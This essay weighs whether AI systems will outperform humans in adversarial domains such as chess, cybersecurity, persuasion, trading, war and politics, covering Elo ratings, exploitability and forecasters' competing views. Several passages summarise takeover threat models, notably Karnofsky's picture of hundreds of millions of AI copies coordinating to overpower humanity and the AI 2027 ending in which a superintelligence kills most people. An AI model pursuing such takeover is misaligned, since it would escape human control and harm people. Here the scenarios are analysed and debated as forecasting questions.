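# Whether and when AI systems will outperform humans across adversarial domains

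## What an adversarial domain is and what it means to outperform humans

An adversarial domain is an activity in which the result depends on opponents who act against you and can adapt to what you do. Chess and other competitive games are familiar examples. Cybersecurity, persuasion, negotiation, trading, war, politics and business rivalry also fit the definition, and far more money and power are at stake in them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, and other programs have since overtaken the best human players of Go and shogi. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether AI systems will soon do better than the best people in most adversarial domains, and about how to estimate when. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "outperforms humans" means, so two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether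 AI has outperformed humans.

A programming contest is a ranked competition rather than an adversarial domain in this sense, because entrants work on the same problems, judges compare their results, and no entrant can interfere with another's code. Predicting how a protein folds is work against nature. It involves no opponent, and proteins do not change how they fold when prediction methods improve. Protecting a building with a burglar alarm is adversarial because burglars learn how alarms work. The same forecast can be used in either a ranked competition or an adversarial domain. Entering an oil price forecast in a tournament is a ranked competition, while trading on it is adversarial, since other traders see the price move and respond.

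Game theorists have their cleanest results for a narrower class, two-player zero-sum games. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes these as adversarial games whose payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one side wins, the other loses. Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum, but negotiation and war are not, because a deal can benefit both sides and a war can ruin both.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

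Anyone who claims that a system outperforms humans has to say which humans. The baseline might be typical experts, the best individual, the best team, or people who use AI tools themselves, and a system can easily beat typical experts but lose to the best one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines claims that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, has arrived. It argues that the decisive weakness of performance-based definitions is that they leave "human" unspecified, so the claim succeeds because the claimant has quietly chosen a favourable comparison group. The claimant often picks the tasks as well. For war, politics and business, the natural baseline is the best team, because the competitors are armies, parties and firms.

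*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that researchers tend to compare AI with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or their own collaborators. It proposes scales that refer to the whole human population instead. At level 0 of an ability nearly everyone succeeds, and each further level divides the share of people who succeed by a constant, B, so about one person in B⁵ succeeds at level 5. If B were 10, that would be one person in 100,000, and a sample of fifty graduate students could not locate that level by itself. The scales suit test questions better than contests, because the difficulty of a contest depends on the opponent.

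*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge which experiments to run, shows what a careful human baseline requires. Its designers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, many from leading laboratories, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but they could not use AI to help design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. On average, the better of two people drawn at random from a field outperforms only about two-thirds of that field, so a system that beats this baseline has outperformed good experts but not necessarily the best person alive.

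Test conditions can bias a comparison as much as the choice of participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers who use a human baseline to report how much time participants had and what resources they could use. People who lack time, tools or a reason to try hard produce an artificially low baseline. According to the standard, readers could then overrate a model's danger. The same error would make AI appear to overtake people earlier than it does.

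The conditions of a comparison should also include cost. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per puzzle. A person could solve one for about $5. Whether o3 outperformed people depends on whether cost counts. Prices fall quickly, so a claim about cost needs a date.

Whether a system outperforms humans also depends on whether we measure its average results or its results against the worst-case opponent. Suppose a program wins 95% of its games against a broad field and the human champion wins 90% against the same field. The program is better on average. But if its losses share a pattern, an opponent who discovers the pattern can steer every game towards it, and the 95% win rate becomes a poor guide to later results. Players have found such attacks on Go programs that beat professionals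 in ordinary play. The problem is milder in tasks without an opponent, such as detecting tumours, because tumours don't adapt to the detection software.

With those choices made, three words can be used precisely. *Parity* is performance that the data cannot distinguish from that of the chosen human baseline. It is easy to find in small samples. If a ten-game match with no draws ends 5–5, either side's true chance of winning a game could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. *Superiority* is a reliable win over the chosen baseline under stated conditions. *Displacement* means that AI systems replace human experts in the work itself, and it does not follow from superiority. Chess professionals still play for prize money, and radiologists still have jobs.

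*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) objects that AI research has treated beating people on discrete tasks, such as Go and StarCraft, as the main measure of success. The objection has force when the question is whether AI will displace people, because a match between a machine and a person does not show how well the two would do together, and employers can choose to use both. It has less force when the question is whether AI is better than people, since such a match tests that directly. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) is cautious about how far a win generalises. It treats parity in one domain as evidence of a specialised competence under well-defined conditions, and notes that a system can be superhuman in a closed setting and brittle in an open one. Adversarial domains range from very closed settings, such as chess, to very open ones, such as politics.

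### Elo ratings and the case of chess

Chess has something that most of these domains lack, a single number for each player. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the system, which infers strength entirely from wins, draws and losses. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76, and every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was a surprise.

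An engine (a chess-playing program) rated near 3700 should score 99.3% against the best human, rated about 2837. The difference, Rb − Ra, is −863. Dividing by 400 gives −2.16, ten to that power is about 0.007, and 1/1.007 is about 0.993. Over a hundred games the human would score about 0.7 of a point, which amounts to one draw, perhaps two, and no wins. More recent ratings give almost the same result. Magnus Carlsen led the world rankings in December 2026 at 2804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Stockfish, a leading free engine, had an estimated rating of about 3650, which gives it an expected score of 99.2% against him.

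The formula also shows how much the choice of human baseline matters. A program rated 2300 would score 99% against a serious amateur rated 1500 and about 5% against Carlsen, and a journalist could accurately report either result. The choice no longer matters for an engine rated 3650, because it beats every human baseline.

These sums put human and engine ratings on one scale, which is not quite valid because a rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, the manual of a commercial engine, notes that engine ratings come purely from games between computers, and the world's top players do not play rated games against Stockfish. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), which gives the results of a volunteer group that tests engines, the same engine, Stockfish 18, is rated 4093 on the list for one chess variant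 with shuffled starting positions and 3829 on the list for another, a difference of 264 points.

In the online discussion *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, grandmaster Larry Kaufman argues that rating gaps from games between computers overstate the gaps on the human scale. He suspects the main cause is the choice of openings, which testers randomise for engines, whereas a weaker human often steers towards a line that leads to a draw. Even if correcting for this halved the 863-point gap, the engine would still score about 92%. The exact figure of 99.3% is therefore uncertain, but the superiority of chess engines is not in doubt.

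The same engine lists contain a good example of parity. On the list where Stockfish 18 is rated 4093, Reckless 0.9.0 leads at 4101. Each rating has an error margin of 8 or 9 points, so the gap is too small to show which engine is stronger. Stockfish is ahead on the other list.

A deeper limit of Elo ratings is their assumption that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) names rock-paper-scissors and the computer game StarCraft II as games that break this assumption, and shows that Elo scores can misrank players even in some games that satisfy it. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when the assumption fails, estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. For example, a program that always chose rock would earn a high rating in a league full of players who chose scissors.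 In domains such as cybersecurity, where a tool may defeat one kind of defence and fail against another, a high rating may reflect the opponents as much as the system.

Radiology has no such number, because radiologists do not play each other. They differ in which diseases they catch and how many false alarms they raise, and a radiologist who flags more scans will usually catch more disease but raise more false alarms. In 2017 a Stanford team published CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and it did better than three of the four radiologists in the comparison. One could report this as beating most radiologists or as losing to the best one, and four people are a small sample of the profession. Much of the medical literature has similar weaknesses. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to AI systems, cites a systematic review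 in which only a tiny fraction of the studies claiming that AI surpassed clinicians had a design that could support the claim.

Persuasion, negotiation and politics are much more like radiology than chess, because no single rating combines performance across their different tasks. A system might beat professional fundraisers at getting strangers to give five dollars and still be hopeless at getting an addict into treatment.

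### Skill ceilings and exploitability

In noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw, so AI can never outperform the best humans. The game has a low skill ceiling, which is the best performance that the rules, the available information and chance allow, and people reached it long ago. Chance and missing information lower the ceiling because, for example, even the best general cannot plan around a storm that nobody could have predicted. In chess, the best humans turned out to be far below the ceiling. For most other domains, nobody knows how much room there is above the best humans, and a forecast that AI will pull far ahead assumes that there is some.

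The safe strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random with probability one-third. No opponent can beat this strategy on average, but it doesn't beat any opponent on average either, even one who always plays rock, because it wins, loses and draws equally often.

The formal measure of safety is exploitability, which *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines as the value of the game minus a strategy's worst-case payoff. The value is what a player can expect when both sides play perfectly, and in rock-paper-scissors it is zero. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times over 100 rounds. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the opponent keeps to these frequencies, always playing scissors wins 60% of rounds and loses 25%, for an average gain of 0.35 a round. No reply does better,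 so the opponent's exploitability is 0.35. A strategy that plays each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

But the player who switched to constant scissors is now far more exploitable than the opponent, because anyone who notices can play rock and win every round. There is a trade-off here between safety and profit. One compromise in the literature is to start with the safe strategy, record what the opponent does, and switch to the best reply once there is enough data. A skilled human negotiator probably does something similar.

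Tests against existing opponents can miss a good part of a system's exploitability. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores programs both on their average return against a population of bots and on how badly any bot in that population can exploit them. On average, the bots achieved 75.2% of the exploitation that an opponent trained specially for the purpose could achieve, and for most programs the share was between 50% and 100%. Rock-paper-scissors is a toy game, so the percentage will not transfer to other domains, but tests against existing opponents will probably underestimate exploitability there too. Most of today's human experts, for example, have not yet had the time or the motive to study the AI systems they face.

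*Easy as ABCs* (2024) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) secures at least the value of the game, even against an opponent who responds perfectly. This guarantee no longer holds when there are more than two players or when the players can both gain. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who follows one of them in the wrong country will crash. No general strategy for diplomacy or coalition politics can be safe in the way that playing at random is safe in rock-paper-scissors, whether the player is an AI system or a human.

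### How the domains compare

Fast feedback lets a system practise, a high ceiling leaves it room to get ahead, and opponents who adapt can erase its lead. These properties have no common scale, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Domain | Speed of feedback | Likely ceiling | How far opponents adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Seconds to hours, with unlimited practice in simulation | Varies from a forced draw (noughts and crosses) to far above the best people (chess) | Within fixed rules; players study each other between games |
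| Cybersecurity | Minutes to days for an attack; much longer to learn that a defence holds | High for attackers while software has flaws; unclear for defenders | Strongly: defenders patch and attackers change methods |
| Persuasion | Minutes for stated opinions, months for lasting behaviour | Uncertain; people can stop listening | Moderately: audiences grow wary and rivals reply |
| Negotiation | Hours to months | Limited by what the other side could get without a deal | Strongly, often within a single conversation |
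| Trading | Milliseconds to years | Limited by chance and by competition | Very strongly: profits shrink as others copy a method |
| War | Days to years, with few repetitions | Unknown; chance and missing information weigh heavily | Very strongly, including changes of weapons and aims |
| Politics | Days for polls, years for elections | Unknown; events outside anyone's control matter a great deal | Strongly, and coalitions can form against a leader |
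| Business rivalry | Days for prices, years for strategy | Unknown; capital, law and luck set limits | Strongly but often slowly |

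## The case that AI will lead in most contests within a few years

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a few years, according to the summary of 80,000 Hours' 2026 podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is right, AI will soon lead in most adversarial domains.

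Several writers make this case, emphasizing different parts of the argument. Human skill covers a narrow range of what is possible, so a system that reaches the bottom of that range soon passes the top. A system can play against itself and learn from its wins and losses. General models now do well in contests they weren't built for. Even a system that is only as good as a person can run in millions of copies, quickly and cheaply. Finally, AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so the other advances come sooner.

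### The narrow human range

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, states the first claim most boldly. Its essay *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025, gives mostly physical reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The essay also cites Go, where within about a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

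These reasons make it likely that machines can think better than people. But whether better thinking wins more contests depends on the skill ceiling, the level beyond which more skill stops helping. In noughts and crosses, a competent player can always force a draw, so a machine can't beat them however much hardware it has.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written on AI risk, sees no reason to think that people are close to the limits that the world's unpredictability puts on useful intelligence. He accepts that such limits exist, as some critics of fast-takeoff stories argue. Errors in a weather forecast, for example, grow with each additional day, and at some point more computing power doesn't help.

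Sotala's main evidence is a forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, which identified "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. The tournament used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, where always answering 50% earns 0.5. After a year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Sotala adds that, according to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations handle only about three causal factors and six steps. One professor in Klein's research predicted the course of Poland's economy after communism fairly well using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, while weaker experts could name only two factors and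 relied mostly on their political views. A machine that could track hundreds of factors might predict even better.

This evidence shows that most forecasters are well below the highest achievable accuracy. It is weaker evidence about superforecasters. They are people too, so the claim that the human range is narrow holds only if it is possible to forecast better than the best of them.

It is also doubtful that the human range is narrow in chess. On the ratings used earlier, the best human is 1,337 points above a serious amateur, while a top engine is only 863 points above the best human. Programs can play well above the best human, but they first had to improve a long way within the human range.

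### How soon is "very soon"?

MIRI claimed in its essay that once AI can do a task at all, it becomes far better at it than any human, either immediately or "very soon afterwards". When MIRI reposted the essay on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, asked for a citation. He thought the claim was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, coding, recognising dogs in pictures and shopping online. He wrote that it was mostly true of Go only if "doing Go at all" meant beating one of the top thousand professionals. He assumed that by "very soon afterwards" MIRI did not mean "typically within 10 years, often within just a few years".

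A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbole and gave dates that mostly supported Greenblatt. Go programs could play reasonably by 2009 and took about eight years to surpass every human. Chess programs were comparable to human players by the mid-1960s and took around forty years. Recognising dogs took perhaps five years, from 2012 to 2017. The defender proposed a milder claim, that once AI competes with professionals at a task, people usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years.

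As a counter-argument, he also described a job that requires an error rate below 10%, where skilled people manage 5%. A program with a 12% error rate cannot do the job. Once it gets below 10%, it does the job faster and more cheaply than any person and never tires, so employers switch almost at once. This is a good argument that AI could displace workers suddenly, but it does not show that AI is better at the task, since the program may still make more mistakes than a skilled person.

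Most of the disagreement is about which level of play to count from. AI took about eight years to surpass the best humans at Go if we count from competent play, and about one year if we count from professional level. Chess is an exception even to the milder claim. A later section measures these crossing times (the time from competent human level to above the best human) more carefully. The shorter count is useful for forecasting only in domains where AI already plays at professional level.

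Another critic in the thread, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, argued that the whole forecast changes if roughly human-level AI exists for several years before anything much stronger, because people will already have been using AI for research and defence when the stronger systems arrive. In a contest, those systems would then face a person or team with AI tools, who would be harder to beat than an unaided expert. MIRI's disputed sentence was still on its website in July 2026.

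In 2025 Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that within four years AI could do everything needed to run an AI company, so he is not a sceptic about short timelines in general. One can expect AI to overtake people soon and still think that MIRI misdescribed how this has happened so far.

### Learning from wins and losses

Self-play is the clearest reason to expect AI to lead in contests early. A program plays against a copy of itself, records the moves and the result, and adjusts its network to favour the moves that led to wins. Then it plays the improved version. Its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so practice is never too easy or too hard, and nobody has to supply examples of good play. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, started with only the rules of Go and could beat any human after three days of training. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* recounts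 that its successor, AlphaZero, became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi in less than 24 hours each, and infers that if the trend continues, AI will eventually be superhuman in every domain.

The inference is doubtful because each of these games gives a free, instant and undisputed score. Sotala's review of human expertise shows how much this kind of feedback matters. It reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters perform well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers, court judges and parole officers perform badly. A weather forecaster does the same task daily and learns the next day whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never find out.

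In war, diplomacy, national politics and business strategy, an AI system can't easily get a score for its performance many times over. The same is true of persuasion if the aim is to change what people do a year later, not just what they tell a pollster that afternoon. Such domains can still reward skill. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose joint work Sotala cites, put warfare in the same category as poker because chance matters a lot in both, but good decisions reliably improve the odds. Unlike warfare, though, poker lets a program play a million hands overnight and learn from the results.

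The shortage of results also makes a lead hard to prove, since a small sample rarely shows whether one side is better or the two are equal. A trading program can make 100 trades in a morning, but 100 American presidential elections take 400 years. Simulated wars and elections can be run faster, but a system that wins them has learned how the simulator works, including whatever its designers got wrong. A negotiating system trained only against copies of itself may settle on habits that real counterparts don't share.

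But poor feedback holds people back too. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on long-term political forecasts, they did no better than attentive newspaper readers. AI might therefore overtake the experts without much training, because they are not very good. I find this plausible for forecasting and advice, where the expert adds little. The argument is weaker for generals and party leaders, because making a better forecast is different from beating an opponent who is trying to stop you.

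### General models without special training

AlphaZero was a general method, but it needed a separately trained network for each game. Large language models are more general, because one network can write code, argue a case and plan a campaign. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. If such models can win contests as a by-product of broad training, developers won't need to build a separate system for each domain, and progress could come in many domains at once.

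The Olympiad, however, is a ranked competition, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model copes with an opponent who studies its habits. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim that a model was "not specially trained". Developers train general models heavily on mathematics and code because a computer can mark the answers, so success in those subjects may owe more to easily marked training problems than to general ability. MIRI itself expects weaker AI systems to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills.

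AI may not need full generality to lead in most contests, though. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (benwr, LessWrong, 2025) points out that an AI system doesn't have to solve a Rubik's cube with its own hands if it can pay or persuade a person to do so. On this view, it matters more that the system can predict people, build coalitions and adjust plans over years, which are the skills with the slowest feedback.

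### Copies, speed and cost

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets superintelligence aside in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) and argues from numbers. He imagines a single system, developed around 2036, that can do whatever a person working remotely could do. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so its owner can use the training computers to run a great many copies afterwards:

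copies running for one year = computation used in training / computation needed to run one copy for a year

If a system took 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run, the computing power used to train it could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, which is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

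His concern is that a population of AI systems could coordinate to overpower humanity, in which case total resources would matter more than who would win a fair match. Numbers help less in some contests than in others. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Numbers help a great deal when one success is enough. If an attempt to break into a network works 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

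But the attempts have to be independent, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all 100 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 2%. Kokotajlo says in another interview with 80,000 Hours that if a few companies each run a million copies of one to three models, there are really only about ten minds. An opponent who finds a weakness in one copy has found it in every copy of that model.

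Karnofsky also wrote before developers began to get better results by letting models reason for longer, which makes running a system more expensive relative to training it. At the prices quoted earlier, o3 cost about 600 times as much per puzzle as a person. Those prices have been falling fast, so this may only delay the outcome he describes, but AI systems could reach human level years before they are cheap enough to run by the million. If a chip can do the work of a well-paid engineer, buyers will also bid up the price of renting it.

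MIRI asks readers to picture superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, which would give them nearly two centuries of thought a week. MIRI concedes that they could not develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car that was 100 times faster would not make grocery shopping 100 times quicker. Faster thinking would not speed up contests proportionally either. If a political campaign spends 20 days thinking and 80 days waiting for voters and rivals to react, instant thought would shorten it from 100 days to 80. But speed alone can decide the result in hacking or trading, where the opponent may have only seconds to respond.

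### AI that speeds up AI research

The fifth claim affects dates the most. AI already helps write the software that companies use to develop AI, and MIRI expects a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Sotala suggests that a system might become superhuman first in mathematics and programming, because both can be learned largely from worked proofs and code. It could then write more efficient software, run larger simulations on the same hardware and predict the world better.

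The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the better learners that faster research produces still need something to learn from. benwr notes that a very rapid cycle of AI research would leave a system to learn about people almost entirely from records, without dealing with them in real time. It might then fail to reach superhuman strategic ability at a realistic cost. benwr thinks this is unlikely, and the records are enormous, but faster research would not increase the number of elections a system could learn from. A later section on forecasts covers the measured speed-up of AI research and how much of it remains after such bottlenecks.

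### What the case implies for dates

People who hold these views give dates that differ more than their confidence suggests. In early 2025 MIRI was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. MIRI's essay also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic and self-described "believer in exponentials", who thought that models at Anthropic's fourth safety level could arrive between 2025 and 2028. The company associates that level with AI becoming the main source of national security risk in a major area. Karnofsky assumed 2036 for the sake of a calculation. Sotala concluded that nobody had a meaningful lower bound on the time needed, and that AI could still plausibly rise to dominance within days or weeks. Without a lower bound, an early date can't be ruled out, but that isn't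 evidence that the date will be early.

The narrow human range and self-play help predict how long AI will take to cross the human range, but not when it will enter that range. If a system reached professional level in some domain in 2027, a crossing as fast as Go's, by MIRI's count, would put it ahead of everyone in 2028, while a ten-year crossing would end in 2037. A forecast of "a few years" for most domains is therefore right only if AI is already at or near professional level in most of them and the crossings are short. Faster AI research could bring about both, which is why people who forecast the earliest dates tend to rely on it.

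Even if all five claims are true, "most contests" is ambiguous. AI could lead in five of the eight domains compared earlier (games, cybersecurity, persuasion, negotiation and trading) while people kept their advantage in war, politics and business, which may matter more. benwr's proposed threshold of "strategically superhuman" agents addresses this. These agents are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. By this definition an agent needs resources as well as skill, so a brilliant strategist confined to a laptop with no money would not qualify.

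One commenter on benwr's post objected that people who use AI keep raising the standard AI has to beat, so AI might never beat it, however powerful it became. benwr replied that a moving standard was acceptable, but that AI systems could copy most of the tools and methods people adopt. If that is right, people with AI tools will stay ahead only while they contribute something the AI lacks, such as legal authority, other people's trust or knowledge that nobody has written down.

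## The case that people keep the advantage, or lose it only in some contests

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to stay competitive with AI at most real tasks, because people can use AI too. They made this case in an April 2025 essay and answered their critics that September in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and don't regard themselves as AI sceptics. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades and at a pace that people and institutions largely set.

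### Little room above trained people

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that few real tasks are like chess, where people think slowly and a program wins because it can do far more calculation in the time available. In many other tasks, they argue, the main obstacle is irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no forecaster could remove because the outcome is partly random or unknowable. If trained people are already close to that limit, AI can't do much better.

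The Brier score makes the idea precise. Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q. On the scale from 0 to 2 used earlier, where lower is better,

expected score = 2p(1 − p) + 2(p − q)²

The term 2p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and 2(p − q)² is the error added by the forecaster's mistake. If a government has a 90% chance of surviving the year, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.20. A forecaster who says 90% has an expected score of 0.18, which no machine can beat.

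Because nobody observes p, we can't tell from human scores alone how much AI could improve on them. In the tournament described earlier, superforecasters scored 0.25. They would get that score if every event had odds of about 85 to 15 and they judged those odds perfectly, in which case AI could not do better. They would also get it if a better-informed forecaster could have known every outcome in advance, while the superforecasters gave the right answer a probability of about 65% each time. AI would then have enormous room to improve on their score.

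Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". The forecasting prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools.

Both predictions are narrower than they first appear. The forecasting prediction could still be true even if AI systems matched a good human team or far outperformed a lone expert without tools. A system much better than the best con artists at talking people out of their savings would refute the persuasion prediction, but one that changed voters' opinions about a tax would not, because it need not have led anyone to act against their own interest.

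*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. For forecasting, "already" goes too far if the evidence is best summarized by the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), which claims only likely parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even that, objecting that the systems may be copying market prices. "Soon" is harder to dismiss, because AI forecasters have been improving quickly.

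The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, made a more basic objection. Evolution did not select people for forecasting accuracy, so there is no particular reason to think they have reached the best possible Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never had a biological limit in mind. They said that someone from the prehistoric savanna, brought to the present, could not predict an election. People today forecast well because they have polls, training and software, and the irreducible error itself falls when the data improve. They claim that forecasting takes relatively little computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

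This answers Alexander, but it makes the view harder to test, because the human standard rises whenever people adopt AI's methods, as in the exchange about benwr's post. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the view true more or less by construction. The objection is fair if the team only forwards the AI's answer. One test is to compare a team that uses an AI with the same AI working alone. If the team does no better, its human members are contributing nothing. In chess, teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines alone, but according to the critique the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they don't expect most tasks to go the same way.

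The critique also offers protein folding as a counterexample. People stalled at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures, for reasons other than speed, until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. So people can be far from the limit in a task that is nothing like chess. But proteins fold in a fairly regular way and do not react to predictions, so the irreducible error was low. It may be much higher for elections. The critique argues more convincingly that we can't judge how random the world is from our present understanding of it, which should make both sides less confident.

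### Why long-term strategy may reward ability less

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, also computer scientists, concede much more to AI. In a 2022 essay, they expected it to surpass current human performance in many fields within a few decades, including hacking and marketing, but doubted that it would gain a similar advantage at leading a company or a country. The essay is about whether AI could take control from humanity, but its argument applies to any long contest.

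Whether people keep the advantage depends on how soon anyone can judge the work. An engineer can test a bridge design before building the bridge, and an investor can judge a one-week share pick after a week. But nobody can assess a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. People can also use AI that does short-term work well. Barak and Edelman therefore imagine a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have at most a small advantage.

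Their main reason is that no one can predict the distant future. In weather forecasting, a sophisticated model's advantage over a simple one shrinks as they forecast further ahead, until neither beats a rule of thumb. If business and politics are similar, a brilliant strategist can predict events only a little further ahead than a competent one.

They add that long tasks are hard to learn. Suppose a program gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 10-step task 35% of the time but a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time, so on the longer task it will almost never get the reward it needs to learn. A chess program can also go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which a government cannot do after a failed reform.

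Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above it, yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

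Edelman conceded in the comments that this might be the weakest part of the essay. Chief executives need many qualities, and few people are exceptional in all of them. If success depended equally on ten unrelated traits, someone in the top 0.1% overall, about three standard deviations above average, would typically be only 0.95 standard deviations above average in each trait. The Swedish figures are therefore roughly what we would expect if intelligence mattered as much as each of nine other traits. They also don't measure the effect of a level of ability that no Swede has ever had.

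Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought the comparison with weather was a mistake. Weather varies within limits, so today's conditions eventually stop mattering, but wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time, so an early advantage in them need not fade. Barak replied that simple rules best capture the predictable part of such growth and that the rest is noise, so elaborate strategies gain little.

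Barak's reply is more convincing about forecasters than about competitors. A company doesn't have to foresee the market ten years ahead if it notices each change sooner than its rivals and responds better. Another commenter mentioned the view that most long-term planning is short-term thinking, such as reasoning and revising plans, applied to long-term questions. If so, AI that is superhuman at short tasks would also have an advantage in long tasks, though the advantage would be smaller when luck matters more.

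The essay also expresses doubt about superhuman persuasion. It argues that a large advantage in intelligence brings limited returns, as anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows. A commenter replied that he was clearly better at this than another dog would be, because he could distract the dog or offer it something it wanted more.

Trust may be a more durable human advantage. One commenter expected people with AI advisers to beat an equally capable AI because others would be more willing to deal with a person. Barak agreed, noting that voters usually choose leaders who seem to share their interests over the cleverest candidates. But another commenter asked how easily a person with an AI adviser could end up just carrying out the AI's decisions. A president who always followed the adviser's recommendations would still hold the office, but the president's own skill would no longer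 affect the result.

### Defenders with strong tools

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies a similar argument to attack and defence. In July 2025 he responded to *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, a superintelligence with its own goals kills most or all of humanity. Buterin accepted much of the timeline for the sake of argument but questioned whether those deaths would follow. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories and solar panels by 2030, as the scenario describes, the second-strongest should by then be able to fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters that protect people from an engineered disease. He also wanted individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because finding every attacker could require one power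 to watch everybody.

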